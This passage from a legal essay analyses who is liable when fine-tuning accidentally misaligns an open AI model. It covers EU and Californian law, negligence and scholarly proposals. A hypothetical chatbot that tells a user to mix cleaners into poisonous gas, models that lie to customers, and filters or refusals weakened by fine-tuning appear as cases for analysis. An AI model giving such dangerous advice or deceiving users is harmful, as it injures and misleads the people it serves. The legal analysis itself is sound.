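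Whether a licence with use restrictions qualifies is debatable, because two paragraphs of the Commission's guidelines support different answers. The first allows no limits on use beyond attribution and a requirement to share on similar terms. The second accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that keep a model out of applications where it would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly.

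Use restrictions alone therefore don't disqualify a licence. The ban on automated decisions in policing in BigCode's OpenRAIL licence would probably be acceptable, though BigScience's ban on all medical advice is harder to call proportionate. But the Llama licences require companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, and the Commission lists thresholds of this kind among the terms that disqualify a licence.

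A clause requiring fine-tuners to test a derivative before sharing it would be a new case, because it restricts distribution rather than use in a dangerous field. The Commission accepts only "limited conditions" on distribution, so a developer who added such a clause to prevent accidents might lose the exemption. The loss would be bearable and would help downstream users, because the developer would then have to document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

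### High-risk systems

A fine-tuner can also become a provider by changing an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains. The rules for high-risk systems suit accidents better but don't apply yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

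If the firm's software counts as a medical device, the firm will eventually have to test it and declare how accurate users can expect it to be. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a third party that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the first provider hadn't planned for it in the original safety assessment. The first provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL licences impose no such duty.

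It is hard to tell how much change counts as substantial. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a worked example in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. That could plainly hurt patients. But the Act sets no numerical threshold, so lawyers would have to decide whether the system needed a new assessment. An assessment of a medical product might also leave out non-medical questions, such as one about a stained bath.

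The company has fewer duties for its general chatbot. It must tell people that they are talking to a machine. However, Mayer Brown reports that under draft guidance from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. The company would then have a good reason to copy the use restrictions into its own terms, though doing so wouldn't make the model safer.

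One part of the Act applies an objective standard to a harmful output. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and anyone who places a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A company that offered an image generator whose filters had stopped working after fine-tuning could therefore break the rule unintentionally. No equivalent rule covers the bath advice, because lawmakers addressed one specific harm rather than general misalignment.

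### Who pays in the EU when nobody was careless?

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's recitals, software is a product and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Member states have until the same day to write them into national law.

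Suppose the accident with the bath happens in the EU, and the company launched its chatbot in January 2027. People are surely entitled to expect that a chatbot won't tell them to make poisonous gas when they ask about a stain. The injured user could claim compensation from the company, even if it had tested the model as well as anyone could.

The company might argue that its software worked and only the information was bad, relying on another sentence in the same recital, under which information is not a product. That argument looks weak, because the recital's examples are media files and e-books, whose content somebody wrote in advance, whereas a chatbot generates each answer on request. No court has ruled on the argument, because the directive does not apply yet.

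The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit it. This defence would seldom apply to emergent misalignment, because researchers described it in 2025 and a short test often reveals it.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where safety rules don't set a threshold for what is substantial, the directive requires the modification to change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. The modification must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. DataGuidance points out that a software update, or an AI system's continued learning, can count as a substantial modification.

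This test suits accidental misalignment much better than the AI Act's test based on share of computation, because fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers takes little computation but can create a new hazard. The firm easily meets the second part of the test. Its best argument is that it doesn't meet the first, because Meta invites people to fine-tune Llama and may have foreseen a medical version. Even if that argument succeeds, the firm could be liable as the maker of a defective component, although the hobbyist's merge would make it harder to prove that the defect came from the firm.

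The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The hobbyist, who earns nothing from the merge, is therefore probably exempt. The firm's position is less certain because it sells software to pharmacies, and a free upload can be part of a business. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. A Llama derivative may also not qualify as "free and open-source", given the restrictions on its use.

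The company can't use the exclusion because it runs the chatbot as a business, even though it got the model for free. Liability without fault will therefore often fall on whoever first builds a free model into a commercial product. The company can't avoid this liability with a disclaimer in its terms, because the directive doesn't allow contracts to limit liability towards the injured person. An indemnity like Meta's can still move the cost from one business to another afterwards.

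### California's 96-hour rule

California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to pass a technical requirement on to its licensees and to revoke the licence of anyone who removes the required feature. The Act is meant to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly users and is open to the public in California. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that the Act is now in effect.

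Such a developer must have its system put a hidden marker in each image, video or audio file it creates. Where feasible, the marker identifies the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The licensing rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, whose text was current in September 2026. If the developer licenses the system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add the marker. If the developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the marker, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

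A developer that breaks the Act faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the system after losing the licence, government lawyers can seek a court order and their legal fees. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the markers.

The revocation rule applies regardless of what the licensee intended. If an image model's own weights produced the marker and fine-tuning accidentally destroyed it, the developer would have to revoke the licence, just as it would if the licensee had removed the marker on purpose. But the duty applies only if the developer knows the marker is gone, so a developer can avoid it by not checking.

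The rule also conflicts with licences that the developer can't revoke. Apache 2.0 and the BigScience licence both describe their copyright permission as irrevocable. A developer covered by the Act would seem to need different terms for an image generator, although no court has considered the point. Henderson and Lemley, who would prefer to restrict harmful uses through statutes rather than private terms, treat the Act as an example of lawmakers relying on licences.

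#### Could a similar rule cover misalignment?

The Act concerns a property that is easy to test, because a file either contains the marker or doesn't, and developers must provide a free tool that detects it. Misalignment is a matter of degree, so lawmakers would first have to choose the test questions, the grader, the baseline and the pass mark. A statute could then require every licence to include a term such as "the derivative's rate of bad answers on this test must not exceed the original's by more than this amount".

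Checking such a term could take fairly little work. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes that fine-tuners publish an upper limit on how often models trained by their method fail, and points out that an auditor can refute a false claim with a few runs. The same logic applies to a single model's answers. Suppose a fine-tuner declares that at most 1% of answers are bad, and an auditor finds six bad ones in 100 independent answers. If the declaration were true, an auditor would find six or more bad answers in only about one in 1,900 such audits.

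The 96-hour limit would have to be dropped, because four days is plenty of time to confirm that a marker is missing, but not to repeat a disputed test, have a person read the flagged answers and retrain the model. A repair period like AI2's 30 days, with the model withdrawn in the meantime, would be more realistic.

Lawmakers could start by requiring anyone who offers a chatbot to the public to keep a working output filter, which an inspector could check by running a few known bad answers through it. A decent filter would miss subtle deception but should detect instructions for making a poisonous gas.

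### Risky agents without intentions

Some scholars would deal with accidents by changing the standard of liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew, but AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If the rules stay as they are, people could escape liability by having a program do what they would otherwise have done themselves.

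Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies, both with precedents in existing law. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, those responsible for an AI program would have to meet the standard of reasonableness instead.

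Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why intention matters in law. In free speech cases, for example, American courts protect speakers who make honest mistakes, because fear of punishment might otherwise silence people with something valuable to say. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its operators the same protection.

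They also consider a chain like the one in the invented example, in which one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public. Each company's duty would depend on its role. In discussing defamation, they list filters, thorough testing, regular updates and reasonable care in choosing fine-tuning data. They would also require warnings, but a warning wouldn't excuse careless design. The licences omit most of these duties.

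The proposal couldn't rewrite the licences. Meta and its licensees agreed to a ban on *intentional* deception, and a court has little reason to replace the word they chose.

One objection is that the liberty argument is about programs, but a person has to pay the damages. A hobbyist who could owe damages for an honest mistake may also well stop sharing models, which would hurt open research somewhat. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful work. This is plausible for companies with lawyers, but less so for people without them.

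Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, doubt that AI conduct should always count as unintentional. They point to experiments in which AI agents pursued goals persistently and developed their own strategies, and suggest factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional. People or institutions would still be responsible. Their approach would matter most for a derivative that consistently lies to customers. A court might treat the lies as intentional and attribute them to a company that knew nothing about them, which seems harsher than asking whether the company had been careful.

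Sometimes there may be nobody to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that AI agents can act with no identifiable human responsible. An anonymous uploader of a merged model presents much the same difficulty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents that obey the law themselves. That could prevent harm before anyone has to sue, but if developers train obedience into the weights, fine-tuning might weaken it as it weakens refusals.

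### Were the firm and the company negligent?

Ordinary negligence already uses the standard that Ayres and Balkin favour. They cite an influential American summary of the law, under which a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The injured user would have to show that the defendant owed this duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of injury.

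The firm's worst mistake was training on thousands of medical answers without having a pharmacist read a sample. Its second worst was failing to test the model. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a method that comes from Judge Learned Hand. Suppose that asking the model 60 everyday questions costs $100 in staff time and that an injury like the user's costs $50,000. The test is worth doing if it lowers the chance of such an injury by more than 1 in 500, which it very likely does for a medical model that strangers can download.

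The research is now well known, so a professional firm can hardly argue that nobody could have expected training on medical data to produce bad advice about cleaning, though that was a good argument in January 2025. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* also argues against excusing developers merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. On that view, it is enough that a carelessly trained model might give somebody dangerous advice.

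Causation is harder to prove. The hobbyist merged the model and the company put it online, and either could have tested it first. People who upload a model for others to build on can expect merges and chatbots, so these steps probably don't free the firm from responsibility. But the user would need to trace the chatbot back to the firm and show that the bad advice came from the firm's training, not from the other model in the merge.

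The case against the company is stronger. If a reasonable person would know that a program might cause harm, Ayres and Balkin would require its host to make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances, and a question about a stain is ordinary. The company took a merged model from a stranger, with no test results, and offered it to the public. It was the last party able to check the model and the only one that could filter the answers. Not knowing about the firm's data doesn't help it much, because it didn't need to know the cause of the problem to find it.

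The company's best defence may come from cases about books. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher had no duty to check the accuracy of a mushroom guide, even though readers who relied on it had fallen seriously ill. A chatbot operator could argue that it likewise has no duty to check a model somebody else made. Ayres and Balkin reject the comparison with authors and journalists, and would treat a language model as a product with a defective design. Their view fits the company's situation better, since the company chose the model, could test it and could have changed its answers at any time.

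The user may recover less than the full loss. Cleaning products often carry a warning against mixing them, and in many American states a court would reduce the damages if the user had ignored the warning.
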